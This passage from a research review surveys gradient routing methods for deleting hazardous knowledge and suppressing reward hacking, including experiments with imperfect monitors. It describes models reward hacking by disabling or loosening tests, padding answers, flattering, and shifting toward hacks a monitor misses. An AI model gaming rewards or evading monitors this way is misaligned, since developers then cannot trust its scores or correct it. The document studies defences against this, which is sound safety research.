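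| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because a larger share of their training was on it. Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others.

Comparing SGTM with the weak filter gives the best evidence of spread. Both models trained on the same medicine, chemistry and environment articles. The weakly filtered model could learn biology only from unlabeled text, and its compute ratio on biology was 0.05. SGTM's ratio was 0.01, which suggests that its forget region absorbed much of the unlabeled biology, even though a tenth of the articles without a biology label counted as certain retain data, from which the region could absorb nothing.

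However, there was little left to absorb. The strict filter removed three more subjects from the training data than the weak filter did, but the penalty on biology rose only from 95 to 96 percent. As measured by loss, the biology in articles on those subjects had taught the weakly filtered model very little. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering looks practical in this setting, but they argue that loss is only a stand-in for dangerous abilities and that a filter's misses would matter more in larger models.

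The penalties near 100 percent are also imprecise. The conversion from loss to compute relies on a curve fitted to four ordinary models of different sizes. The smallest used about 1.8 percent as much compute as the largest, so a penalty of 99 percent lies outside the range of the data. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the sizes of the differences between them.

### Missing knowledge or damage?

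SGTM predicted biology worse than the strictly filtered model, which is odd because the filtered model had trained on no medicine, chemistry or environment articles. Perhaps the forget region also absorbed biology from more distant subjects, such as farming or food. Deletion may also have made the network worse at predicting biology texts than a lack of biology knowledge alone would. In relearning tests, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than that of a weakly filtered model, so part of the difference was probably superficial.

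Shilov and colleagues checked whether a few tokens with extreme losses had raised the average loss. They found a moderate increase across many biology tokens, so the model had not just stopped predicting a few technical terms. This check can't distinguish missing knowledge from damage, because damage could also raise the loss on many tokens.

The SGTM model was already poor at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85 percent. Labeled articles could train only the forget region, which was apparently too small to learn the subject well. Deletion then lowered the compute ratio on biology from about 0.15 to 0.01. So the high final loss is partly due to biology that the model never learned.

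This matters to a developer who also wants a version of the model with the knowledge intact. Shilov and colleagues tried a variant with four times as many hidden units in the forget region, in which labeled articles could also update the embeddings and some of the shared MLP weights. Its biology penalty was only 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after, so more biology remained than with either filter.

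On Wikipedia, SGTM had a higher biology loss than either filter at any given loss on other subjects, but other forms of localized training lost their advantage. The original version of gradient routing, which had beaten filtering on the children's stories, only matched the weak filter. It was also so inefficient that its final losses were about the same as the losses the weakly filtered model had reached 20 percent of the way through training. Two versions of SGTM with looser masks did worse than both filters. The spread to unlabeled biology, or at least its benefit over filtering, depends heavily on how strictly the mask protects the shared region.

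Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the subject to remove and history, biography and transportation as its neighbors. SGTM again had a higher loss on the removed subject than either filter at any given loss on the rest. Its loss on the rest was again somewhat higher at the end of training. So the result isn't specific to biology, although both experiments used the same corpus and classifier.

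### The cost to neighboring subjects

Absorption also affects knowledge the developer wants to keep. If the forget region's features for cells and proteins help predict an unlabeled article about a heart drug, the shared region learns less about the drug. Deleting the forget region then removes useful medical knowledge.

The Wikipedia results fit this account. On the adjacent subjects, SGTM's compute penalty was 38 percent and the weak filter's was 7 percent, although both models had trained on all the adjacent articles. SGTM also had a larger penalty on general knowledge, but the gap there was 15 points, about half the 31-point gap on adjacent subjects. Subtracting compute penalties gives only a rough comparison, but SGTM does seem to have had an additional penalty on subjects close to biology.

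Some of this penalty is unavoidable. The weak filter removed no adjacent articles and still had a 7 percent penalty on them, because learning biology helps a model predict medicine and chemistry. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one capability may inevitably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that gradient routing could plausibly make the trade-off more efficient. Gradient routing did so on Wikipedia, at least compared with the strict filter, which removed less of the model's biology capability and had a 67 percent penalty on the adjacent subjects.

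A developer could try to preserve the model's medical knowledge by marking more medical articles as certain retain data, but the shared region would then also learn any virology in those articles.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage to neighbors in much larger models that had already finished pretraining. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. In every layer, the researchers copied the eight experts that the router chose most often for hazardous papers relative to general text, and weakened the originals. During further training, hazardous text updated only the copies and the routers, while general text updated only the other experts and the routers. The researchers then deleted the copies and suppressed the remaining hazardous knowledge with a light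 version of RMU, the unlearning method from the children's-story experiment.

To measure the effect, they used multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25 percent. The table gives the accuracy before and after the whole procedure:

| Model | Hazardous biology | Ten biology and health subjects | Other academic subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% |
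| Intern-S2 | 83.4% → 29.6% | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% → 33.6% | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% |

The models lost 20 to 22 points of accuracy on ordinary biology and health, but less than 3 on other subjects. An average over all subjects would hide most of this loss, because the ten neighboring subjects account for only 15 percent of the questions. When the researchers removed cybersecurity knowledge instead, accuracy fell by 15 to 23 points on computer science and by less than 2 on everything else.

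Deleting the experts seems to have caused most of the damage to neighboring subjects. When Jin and colleagues applied only the RMU step to Intern-S2, accuracy on hazardous biology fell to 33.3 percent, nearly as low as with the full procedure, but accuracy on the biology and health subjects stayed at 85.8 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored most of the hazardous knowledge, so the RMU step may have spared the neighboring subjects partly because it removed so little.

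They also ran a kind of control that the virology-word experiment lacked. In Intern-S2, before the RMU step, deleting the copied experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 79.4 to 64.3 percent. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9 percent on average, so the loss of hazardous knowledge depended on which experts they deleted.

These results are only indirect evidence about absorption, because the models already knew the subjects. Experts that respond to hazardous papers probably handle a lot of ordinary biology too, so copies of them probably contain both kinds of knowledge. In the Qwen3.5 biology run, the copies didn't change during training, so the damage to neighbors must have come from copying and weakening existing experts and from retraining the rest of the model.

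Roland and colleagues found a narrower effect when they trained models from scratch with a separate module for each subject. Deleting a module raised the loss mainly on a sparse set of tokens specific to its subject, unlike the broad increase on Wikipedia. But they didn't measure other branches of biology separately, so their results don't show how much immunology a model loses along with virology.

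Nobody has varied the distance between labeled and unlabeled subjects step by step. Shilov and colleagues average the results for medicine, chemistry and the environment, and their tests leave out physics, mathematics and the remaining sciences. For a finer test, a researcher could label only one of the 64 Wikipedia topics and plot the shared region's loss on each of the others against its similarity to the labeled one, with the same deletion in an unrouted model as a control.

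## Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning experiments with an imperfect monitor

The way a developer uses labels doesn't change a pretraining corpus, but it can change the training examples in reinforcement learning, because the model produces them. Suppose a monitor (a program that reads the model's attempts and flags bad ones) misses some kinds of bad attempt. If flagged attempts lose reward, training favors the kinds the monitor misses, and more bad attempts go unlabeled. Localized training avoids this because a flag determines which parameters an attempt can change and doesn't affect its reward.

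The concept to remove in these experiments is a behavior, usually reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. *Countdown-Code* (2026) scores each attempt with a proxy reward, which is used in training, and a true reward, which measures what the developer wants. An attempt is a reward hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The hacks are the forget data, and the monitor's flags are the labels.

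### A diamond, a ghost and a supervisor who can't always see

Cloud and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with a very small network. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost in random places. An episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. The goal was to train the agent to head for the diamond and not the ghost.

The supervisor often can't tell which of the two squares the agent has reached. At the start of each episode, a random draw determines whether the supervisor can identify each square, independently and with probability *p*. The agent sees the results of these draws, so it can learn to misbehave when the supervisor can't check. No reward function can therefore specify the intended behavior.

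Under naive training, the agent received a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost that the supervisor could identify and +1 for reaching anything else. It learned to go to the ghost whenever the supervisor couldn't identify the ghost and the ghost was closer than the diamond.

For gradient routing, Cloud and colleagues rewarded the agent equally for reaching either square. The network had two modules, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a gate that combined them:

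output = *g* × diamond expert + (1 − *g*) × ghost expert

The gate computed *g*, a number between 0 and 1, from the state of the grid. If the supervisor could identify the square, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favor that expert. In all other episodes, the whole network trained as usual. After training, the researchers fixed *g* at 1, which removed the ghost expert.

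The resulting agent earned some true reward even when *p* was only 1 percent. At 5 percent, it did about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels.

Data filtering, which trains only on episodes with a known outcome, failed to produce the right behavior when *p* was below 0.4, no matter how long training lasted. At *p* = 0.1, the supervisor can identify neither square in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of episodes. If the agent reaches either square in one of those episodes, the filter discards the episode, so training never rewards the agent for finding a diamond in it.

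Cloud and colleagues also tried a filter with access to every outcome that keeps only a random fraction *p* of episodes. The agent trained on these episodes did learn to go to the diamond in all cases. At *p* = 0.1, it needed three to four times as many training steps as gradient routing to reach the same score, but its final score was about 0.2 higher. The systematic gap therefore harmed filtering far more than the shortage of data did.

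The agent trained with gradient routing scored lower in the end because it still walked into ghosts that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting the ghost expert removed the tendency to seek ghosts but didn't teach the agent to avoid them.

It's unclear how much of this success comes from absorption, because the gate was essential. When Cloud and colleagues fixed *g* at 0.5 during training, the experts began to specialize, but on average the difference between them later disappeared. Using the gate without routing didn't reliably produce specialization either. Each expert's gradient is multiplied by its gate weight, so at *g* = 0.9 the diamond expert's output gets nine times the gradient of the ghost expert's. The gate therefore works like a classifier that learns from the labeled episodes where to send the unlabeled ones. The pretraining methods that succeeded with missing labels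 have no such component.

### How GRAFT works

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues applied localized training to finished language models with a method called Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT). They freeze the pretrained model and add two adapters, small sets of extra hidden units in the MLP of every layer. The forget adapter is the forget region, and the retain adapter stays in the model after training. Together, the adapters add about 0.7 percent to the size of a model with 8 billion parameters.

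There was some reason to doubt this would work. In the discussion of their 2024 post, Cloud and colleagues reported that they had tried several ways to turn Expand, Route, Ablate into a fine-tuning method for removing knowledge, without success. One of them suspected that fine-tuning is too late because the model has already settled on how to represent a concept.

Behavior may be easier to separate than knowledge. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, the processing that a behavior requires, from a disposition, the processing that determines whether the model engages in that behavior. Cybersecurity research and criminal hacking need many of the same capabilities, but the disposition to do harm might still be separable. GRAFT mainly deals with dispositions, because the frozen model can already write a cheating solution and the adapters have to learn how often to do so.

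Cloud and colleagues also expected a problem with dispositions. Once the developer deletes the part of the network that governed behavior in some situations, another part has to take over in situations it never handled during training. Ward and colleagues deal with this through anchor updates, which train the model with the forget adapter off, ideally on tasks that offer no opportunity to hack. Their procedure treats examples in three ways:

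| Example | Adapters in use | Forget adapter | Retain adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt with a flag | both | learns at double strength | stays fixed |
| Attempt without a flag | both | learns | learns |
| Anchor example | retain only | stays fixed | learns |

The doubling compensates for the mask, which makes a flagged attempt change one adapter instead of two. Without the doubling, training would strengthen flagged behavior less than unflagged behavior, and the monitor would act as a mild penalty. Ward and colleagues also had to modify the optimizer, because the usual one, Adam, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradients, which would have canceled the doubling.

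The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. As a further correction, Ward and colleagues take this average over unflagged attempts only. Suppose two flagged hacks and one honest solution each earn a reward of 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. The average over all four is 0.75, so before rescaling, the honest solution gets +0.25 and the wrong answer gets −0.75. Only these two attempts train the retain adapter, so it would mostly learn what not to do. With the flagged hacks excluded, the average is 0.5, and the two attempts get +0.5 and −0.5.

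### Arithmetic problems with an editable test

The largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the task from *Countdown-Code*. The model receives a few numbers and must combine them into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. It returns two files, a short program containing the expression and the test that checks the program. It earns full reward if the program passes the returned test, so it can cheat by changing the files. Ward and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hack: disabling the test, loosening one of its rules, and replacing the problem with an easier one. Their monitor flags every hack of the first kind and none of the others.

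Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that made it hack in 4.7 percent of attempts. Fewer than half of these hacks were of the kind the monitor could detect.

With no safeguard, the model learned to disable the test in most attempts, and two of the three training runs collapsed. A reward penalty for flagged attempts eliminated that kind of hack, but the model then loosened a rule in about 26 percent of attempts. A developer who knew only about the first hack would have seen high reward and no flags. When Ward and colleagues simulated that developer's choice among the models trained by the other methods, the selected model was a penalized one that hacked in 28 percent of attempts.

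With GRAFT and both adapters on, the model disabled the test in up to 38 percent of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacks of all kinds to 1.6 percent, on average over eight runs. The ablated model solved 79.2 percent of problems in a version of the task that doesn't allow hacking, compared with 60.2 percent before reinforcement learning. (Elsewhere, Ward and colleagues put the gain at roughly 16 points instead of 19.)

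They also trained both adapters on every attempt, without the monitor, and then deleted one. That model solved as many problems as the GRAFT model, but it hacked in about 22 percent of attempts. The GRAFT model's low hack rate therefore depends on routing. The anchor updates, which used ordinary programming problems, made no significant difference here. Without them, the hack rate was 0.4 percent and the model solved 77.8 percent of the problems.

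This is a good result for the developer but weak evidence that the labels spread. The two undetectable kinds of hack never became common during GRAFT training, so the forget adapter had almost no unlabeled hacks to absorb. Disabling the test already earned full reward, which presumably left little to gain from finding another way to cheat. The penalty had removed the reward for disabling the test, which led to the undetectable hacks.

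GRAFT's advantage also depends on the task. When Ward and colleagues allowed hacking on only half of the problems, all the methods reached about the same solve rate. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt and removes the request after training, also matched GRAFT on hacking in this setting.

### Hacks the model had never practiced

A better test of spread came after training. Ward and colleagues gave the model two other sets of programming problems in nearly the same format and measured its hack rate with and without the forget adapter:

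| Problems | Before reinforcement learning | Both adapters on | Forget adapter deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1.4% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| LeetCode | 11.5% | 39.6% | 9.9% |

On the LeetCode problems, the model mostly hacked by writing solutions that fit only the visible test. It couldn't have practiced this on the arithmetic task, where such a hack is impossible. Training on one kind of hack therefore made another kind more common, and deleting the forget adapter removed the increase. This supports the first step of the absorption hypothesis, in which the forget region acquires features that are useful beyond the labeled examples.

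The support is limited, though, because the model already wrote such solutions in 8.8 percent of attempts before reinforcement learning, so GRAFT strengthened an existing behavior rather than creating a new one. Results also varied a lot between runs. The standard deviation on LeetCode was 15 points with both adapters on.

The increase also depended on the wording of the prompt. Ward and colleagues tested five more prompts that were less like the training prompts. With four of them, the hack rate with both adapters on stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. What the forget adapter had learned applied to several kinds of hack, but mainly when the prompt resembled those used in training.

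### Why the kind of monitor error matters

In the simple questions described earlier, "A banana is yellow" earns a reward of 1.0, and adding one padding word raises it to 1.1. With a penalty of 2 for flagged answers, an answer with "actually" earns −0.9. The monitor misses "indeed", so an answer with it still earns 1.1, and training favors that word.

If the monitor instead catches half of all padded answers at random, a padded answer earns 1.1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 on average, much less than the plain answer. The model has no undetectable form of padding to switch to, so the penalty works even though the monitor misses half the cases.

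*Steering RL Training* tested monitors with random errors while training Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the grading. Without a safeguard, the trained model exploited the loophole, or "hacked", in 79 percent of attempts. A penalty from a perfect monitor reduced this to almost zero. With labels flipped at random to make the monitor 90 percent accurate, the penalized models hacked in 15 percent of attempts on average, and only one of the three runs learned to hack. At 70 percent accuracy, the model probably also began to associate the penalty with legitimate parts of its code, which made it worse at programming.

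In the same experiments, a monitor that read the model's internal activations was only 80 percent accurate during training, but penalizing the behavior it flagged eliminated hacking. It outperformed the monitor with 90 percent accuracy, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a monitor will work. If a monitor's errors are mostly random, a penalty may be enough to prevent reward hacking without localized training.

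### Six small environments with blind spots

Ward and colleagues designed six small tasks in which a penalty does fail. They trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and made hacking possible on half of the prompts in each task. The last column of the table shows what share of the model's hacks the monitor could detect before training, calculated from the hack rates they report:

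| Task | Behavior that earns unintended reward | Detectable share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a phrase | repeating it too often | 33% |
| Add two numbers | padding words | 81% |
| Sort a list | copying the list unsorted | 30% |
| Questions about objects | padding words | 20% |
| Questions about cities | padding words | 59% |
| Questions asked by a persona | flattery | 33% |

Penalizing flagged attempts, or leaving them out of training, produced models that hacked almost only in ways the monitor couldn't detect. GRAFT had the lowest hack rate of the methods tested and still did better than the original model on the intended tasks. Before ablation, the GRAFT model hacked often and hadn't learned to favor hacks the monitor misses.

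These experiments are the clearest tests of a systematic gap in the labels. In some tasks, the model kept producing undetectable hacks throughout training, which earned reward and updated the retain adapter. Even so, the ablated model rarely hacked. Ward and colleagues offer three possible explanations, only one of which is absorption.

The anchor updates in these tasks included a penalty, which complicates the comparison with penalty training. Ward and colleagues couldn't find suitable tasks without loopholes for such a weak model, so for a fifth of the attempts they turned the forget adapter off, kept the same task and penalized flagged hacks. The penalty can't explain the low rate of undetectable hacks, since a penalty alone makes those more common. As a check, they replaced the penalized attempts with prompts on which hacking is impossible. The ablated model still didn't hack, even with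 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt, but in that version the improvement on the intended tasks may have come from the anchor prompts.

Without any anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six environments and below the original model's in a third environment. Cloud and colleagues had predicted this problem for dispositions.

Ward and colleagues then removed labels at random in addition to the systematic gap, flagging each detectable hack with a probability of 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0.1. At 0.1, the labels in the task about objects would have covered only 2 percent of the hacks the model produced at the start, because only 20 percent of those hacks were detectable. GRAFT led to less hacking than a penalty at every setting, and often reduced hacking significantly even at 0.1. These results are averages over three runs of a tiny model, but no other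 experiment has combined both kinds of missing label in this way.

GRAFT often did worse than the penalty on the intended task. Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so some of the skill learned from them ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is removed. In some tasks, the ablated model also stopped hacking only after the training reward had leveled off, so a developer who stops training at that point might stop too early.

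Hacking can also keep a model from learning the intended task. In one version of the sorting task, Ward and colleagues removed the instruction that distinguished prompts where hacking is rewarded from those where it isn't. The model then copied the list on every prompt and never learned to sort. GRAFT can't fix this because it leaves the reward unchanged, whereas a penalty at least makes honest attempts more worthwhile.

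### When swapping the labels breaks the method

In the addition task, the monitor flagged padded answers that contained "indeed" and missed those with only "actually", "exactly" or "quite". When Ward and colleagues swapped the two groups but kept the task, padding words and training method the same, the ablated model hacked at a rate of about 60 percent.

In the tasks with cities and personas, GRAFT still reduced hacking to about zero after the same swap. The paper's explanation is that the monitor could still detect a substantial share of the hacks in those tasks. The initial hack rates fit this at first glance. After the swap, the detectable share would be about 41 percent for cities and 67 percent for personas, but only 19 percent for addition.

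However, the share was just as low, at 20 percent, in the task about objects, where GRAFT worked. That task used the same four padding words, with "indeed" as the undetectable one. The initial share of labeled hacks therefore can't fully explain the failure.

The model's behavior later in training may matter more. Ward and colleagues had adjusted the original tasks so that ordinary training would produce a high rate of detectable hacks. Swapping the groups in the addition task reverses this, so training favors the unlabeled hacks. As the model produces more of them, a smaller share of its hacks is flagged, and the forget adapter gets little training that the retain adapter doesn't also get. In the task about objects, ordinary training leads to frequent use of both "indeed" and "actually", so flagged hacks would stay common. Nobody has tested this explanation, but plotting the flagged share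 of hacks during training would be an easy first step.

The failure also affects how much weight the six successes deserve. Although Ward and colleagues didn't choose the blind spots to suit GRAFT, they chose tasks in which the common hacks were detectable. A developer can't choose tasks this way in practice, because it requires knowing about the hacks that the monitor misses.

### Imitating recorded attempts

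In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates recorded examples, so a developer's labels can't change what the data contain. Ward and colleagues used this method to train their largest model, Qwen3-32B, on recordings of stronger models working through multi-step programming tasks. Half of the recordings showed reward hacking, and the researchers labeled a random 20 percent of those. For every 100 recordings, there were 10 labeled hacks, 40 unlabeled hacks and 50 honest solutions, so hacks still made up about 44 percent of the unlabeled data.

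They tested the model on 99 new tasks with exploitable grading, both with and without a prompt that told it to look for exploits. With that prompt, the results were striking:

| Model | Share of tasks hacked |
|---|---|
| No further training | about 30% |
| Trained only on honest examples | about 30% |
| Two adapters, no routing, one deleted | about 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained with perfect labels on only honest examples. Comparing GRAFT with the version without routing suggests that labels on a fifth of the hacks determined where the model stored much of what it learned from the other hacks. The recorded hacks were present throughout training, so a shortage of new hacks can't explain this result, though it might explain the one in the arithmetic task.

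But GRAFT hacked less than a model that had never trained on hacks. Perfectly removing what the hacking examples taught would have left a hacking rate of about 30 percent, not zero. The retain adapter may have learned to counteract the forget adapter. While both are on, the forget adapter pushes the model towards hacking, and the retain adapter can lower the loss on honest examples by pushing the other way. Ablating the forget adapter then leaves only the push away from hacking. If so, the rate of zero overstates how completely the forget adapter absorbed the hacks. Ward and colleagues add that a model that won't hack when told to isn't necessarily better, since it is failing to follow instructions.

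Without the prompt, models trained with nearly every method hacked on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. These included the model trained with both adapters but no routing, which also solved more tasks honestly than the GRAFT model did. This experiment therefore shows no clear benefit from routing in ordinary use.

Each result comes from a single training run. Even if results didn't vary between runs, zero hacks in 99 tasks would be compatible with a true hack rate of up to about 3 percent. The labels were also missing at random, so this experiment provides less evidence about blind spots than the six small ones do, even though it used a larger model.

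The anchor data included hacks because Ward and colleagues drew it at random from 1 percent of the unlabeled examples. As a result, about 0.4 percent of the unlabeled examples were hacks that trained the retain adapter while the forget adapter was off. With a fixed dataset, the damage is limited to those hacks. In reinforcement learning, a hack that earns reward in an anchor update becomes more likely in later attempts, so even a few hacks could spread.

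### Replacing the labels with a starting point

All of these methods still need a person or program to label a few hacks. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent project that tried to do without labeled attempts. In July 2026, one researcher tested this using Qwen3-4B and the programming problems from *Steering RL Training*. The researcher wrote about 20 pairs of solutions, each with an honest version and a cheating one, and averaged the differences between the model's activations on the two. The resulting list of numbers, a steering vector, was supposed to point towards hacking, so that training could route any attempt that matched it.

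This reduced the deployed model's hack rate from 0.323 to zero, but a vector made from texts about vampires and werewolves did the same, and a random direction reduced it to 0.094. To save computing time, the researcher had added hacks written by another model to the early training batches, while the model itself wrote all the honest solutions. The vector therefore only had to separate one model's text from the other's, and almost any meaningful direction could do that.

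Once every attempt came from the model itself, no steering vector could separate hacks from honest solutions well enough. Even a direction fitted to the true labels scored only 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The researcher considered precision essential and said that nobody had tested false positives in gradient routing, but Shilov and colleagues had done so with simulated classifiers.

The researcher then gave up routing individual attempts and used the pairs only to choose the adapters' starting values. One adapter started in the direction of hacking and the other in the opposite direction, and every attempt trained both. If absorption works as Cloud and colleagues describe, the first adapter should have a head start on hacks and take up most of what the model learns from them. The hack rate reached 0.529 with both adapters on. Resetting the first adapter to its starting values cut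 the rate by 63 percent, to 0.195, and the model then solved 17 percent of the problems.

A control run with the two directions reversed makes this result less impressive. The researcher reset the adapter that had started in the direction away from hacking, which should have removed few of the hacks. The final hack rate was 0.22, hardly higher than 0.195, and the model solved 15 percent of the problems. The starting direction may have had some effect, but the difference is small and so was the test. Most of the drop could have come from removing either half of what the model had learned.

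## Measurements inside the network and competing explanations

Most experiments so far measure how a model performs after the forget region is removed. The absorption hypothesis predicts a high loss on Spanish or a low hack rate, but other processes could produce the same results. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure what unlabeled examples change inside the network, and they have done very little of this.

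### Where unlabeled examples change the network

The most direct evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues. They took a model that had trained on English and Spanish stories, with every Spanish story labeled. They then ran test stories in both languages through it with the whole network active and no masks. For each story and each region, they computed

relative gradient norm = length of the region's gradient / length of the region's parameters

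where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Spanish stories had larger relative gradients in the forget region than in the shared region, and English stories had the opposite pattern. The forget region's gradients were also much larger on Spanish than on English. Shilov and colleagues conclude that absorption does occur in practice.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. All the Spanish in training had labels, so the labels alone had made the forget region specialize. The gradients indicate which region would learn from one more story if it arrived unlabeled at the end of such a run. They don't cover runs where labels are missing from the start, when unlabeled stories arrive before the forget region has learned any Spanish.

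Relative gradients also don't show how an update divides between the regions. In this model, the forget region has about one in 32 of the parameters in each layer. If individual parameters are of similar size, the shared region's parameter vector is √31, or about 5.6, times as long as the forget region's. If the forget region's relative gradient on a Spanish story is three times as large as the shared region's, its actual gradient is still only about half as long (3/5.6). Under plain gradient descent, each region's contribution to reducing the loss is proportional to the squared length of its gradient, so the shared region would account for 31/(31 + 9), or 78 percent, of the reduction. The forget region would account for the other 22 percent, with only about 3 percent of the parameters.

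The results for the shared region are weaker. Its gradients were almost as large on Spanish stories as on English ones, even though the low leakage implies that it learns very little from unlabeled Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that gradient direction may explain the discrepancy. Suppose the shared region's gradient on an unlabeled story is (3, 4), and its gradient on Spanish text after ablation is (4, −3). The inner product is zero, so a step on the story does not improve the ablated model's Spanish, even though the story's gradient has a length of 5. Gradients from different stories can also cancel. A hundred gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 100 if they point the same way, but typically to only about 10 if their directions are random.

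Even without localized training, the way an example's gradient is distributed across the parameters can indicate something about the example's content. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) expresses each example's gradient as proportions across the parameters. In image classifiers and language models that had learned some wrong labels, a mislabeled example's proportions resembled those of its true class. But a concentrated gradient isn't always specific to a concept. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) finds that, in an image classifier, gradients fall mostly in the late layers both for the class to be removed and for the classes to be kept. A measurement on forget data therefore means little without the same measurement on retain data, which the Spanish experiment included.

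Ward and colleagues did not see the same pattern in exploratory runs on small reinforcement learning tasks, where gradient norms did not differ strongly between the two adapters. They haven't published the measurements, so it's hard to know how much weight to give them. The effect may also be harder to measure in these tasks. Nearly every word of a Spanish story is Spanish, but "A banana is actually yellow" differs from the honest answer by one word, and a norm over the whole answer could easily hide the effect of that word. Still, GRAFT removed hacking in tasks of this kind, so either gradient norms are a poor measure of absorption, or something other than absorption kept the retain adapter from learning the hacks. Roland and colleagues have not tested absorption directly.

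### Three ways for the shared region to learn less

Ward and colleagues point out that what the retain adapter learns from undetected hacks depends on how often they occur and how much each one changes it. Their three explanations correspond to the three factors in a rough product:

learning in the shared region ≈ number of unlabeled forget examples × size of each update × share of the update that reaches the shared region

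The number can fall only in reinforcement learning, where a model that already earns full reward from flagged hacks has little to gain from finding others. Ward and colleagues call this preempting exploration.

Inoculation reduces the size of each update. If the forget region already makes an unlabeled example likely, little error remains for any part of the network to learn from. If this explanation is right, updates should be small in both regions, and a forget region that has stopped learning should still protect the shared region.

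Absorption, in Ward and colleagues' narrow sense, reduces the share, and this requires a forget region that can still learn. The original three-step hypothesis combines absorption with inoculation.

| Experiment | Fewer unlabeled examples | Smaller updates | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining with missing labels | impossible, fixed data | possible, not measured | possible, some support from gradient norms |
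| Arithmetic with an editable test | likely, other hacks stayed rare | little left to explain | little left to explain |
| Six small tasks | not where undetected hacks continued | possible, not measured | possible, but norms separated weakly in exploratory runs |
| Imitating recorded attempts | impossible, fixed data | possible, but a frozen adapter did worse | possible, not measured |

Preempting exploration probably explains the largest reinforcement learning result, but it can't be the general explanation. For the other experiments, the main question is whether inoculation is enough to explain the results.

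### Inoculation adapters

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a method that rules out absorption in the narrow sense. They train an adapter on examples of an unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns from data that show both a wanted and an unwanted trait. They discard the first adapter before deployment. A frozen adapter can't take up any part of an update, so its protection can't come from reducing the second adapter's share of the update.

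One experiment used a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on harmful advice about extreme sports that had been translated into French. The goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without the broad misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause. The frozen adapter had been trained on ordinary chat questions with misaligned answers. The final model was less misaligned than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it used French about as much.

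On average across nine such experiments, the frozen adapter suppressed unwanted traits more than inoculation prompting did, but preserved less of the wanted traits. The confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the advantage is.

Attaching the adapter lowered the initial loss on the training data, as inoculation requires. A random adapter of the same magnitude had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in several experiments, but significantly less than one trained on the relevant trait. The protection therefore depends mainly on what the frozen adapter has learned.

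It also carried over between sources. The frozen adapter was always trained on a different collection of texts from the task data, and an adapter trained on matching texts worked no better. This is encouraging for a developer whose labels come from only some sources, but the adapters were trained on a wide variety of examples, which a narrow filter might not supply.

In their experiment with recorded attempts, Ward and colleagues compared GRAFT with a version of this method in which they trained a forget adapter on the labeled hacks alone, froze it, and then trained the retain adapter on the unlabeled data. GRAFT worked better, which they take as a sign that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the full explanation.

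But GRAFT's forget adapter also kept learning from the unlabeled hacks, which outnumbered the labeled ones by four to one. It may have become better at predicting hacks, which would have made later updates even smaller. A second trainable adapter also helps by itself. Suppose the forget adapter already accounts for 60 percent of what there is to learn from an unlabeled hack. If it is frozen, the retain adapter has to learn the other 40 percent. If both adapters learn equally fast, the retain adapter learns only 20 percent, even though the hack has no special tendency to strengthen the forget adapter. The comparison, based on one training run per method, is therefore evidence against a frozen adapter but not against inoculation.

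### Why the forget region has to take part

Inoculation and absorption both require the forget region to be active when the model processes an unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues use this requirement to explain why DEMix fails when labels are missing.

Keeping the region on can make the model worse on other data. Roland and colleagues measured this on stories sorted by topic. When modules never trained on general stories, the compute ratio on those stories was 0.98 with all modules off but only 0.87 with one on. Turning a random module on for about half of the general batches brought both figures to around 0.93, so the modules did less harm but the shared region on its own was slightly worse.

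A gate that adjusts the forget region's strength to each input should make ablation less disruptive, because the network has already learned to work with the region almost off. But the gate may not avoid this problem, and it can undo the protection. Suppose the forget region could predict an unlabeled text perfectly at full strength, and the gate multiplies its output by *w*. A fraction 1 − *w* of the error then remains for the shared region to learn from, which is 90 percent at *w* = 0.1. The gate is most likely to set *w* too low on kinds of text that the labels never covered, where the developer most needs absorption.

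Riché and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they added gates to their method. Gates that could weaken the frozen adapter preserved more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. Gating both adapters preserved still more of the wanted trait and weakened suppression further. In the experiment with the diamond and the ghost, a gate was essential, but the labeled episodes trained it directly to choose the right expert.

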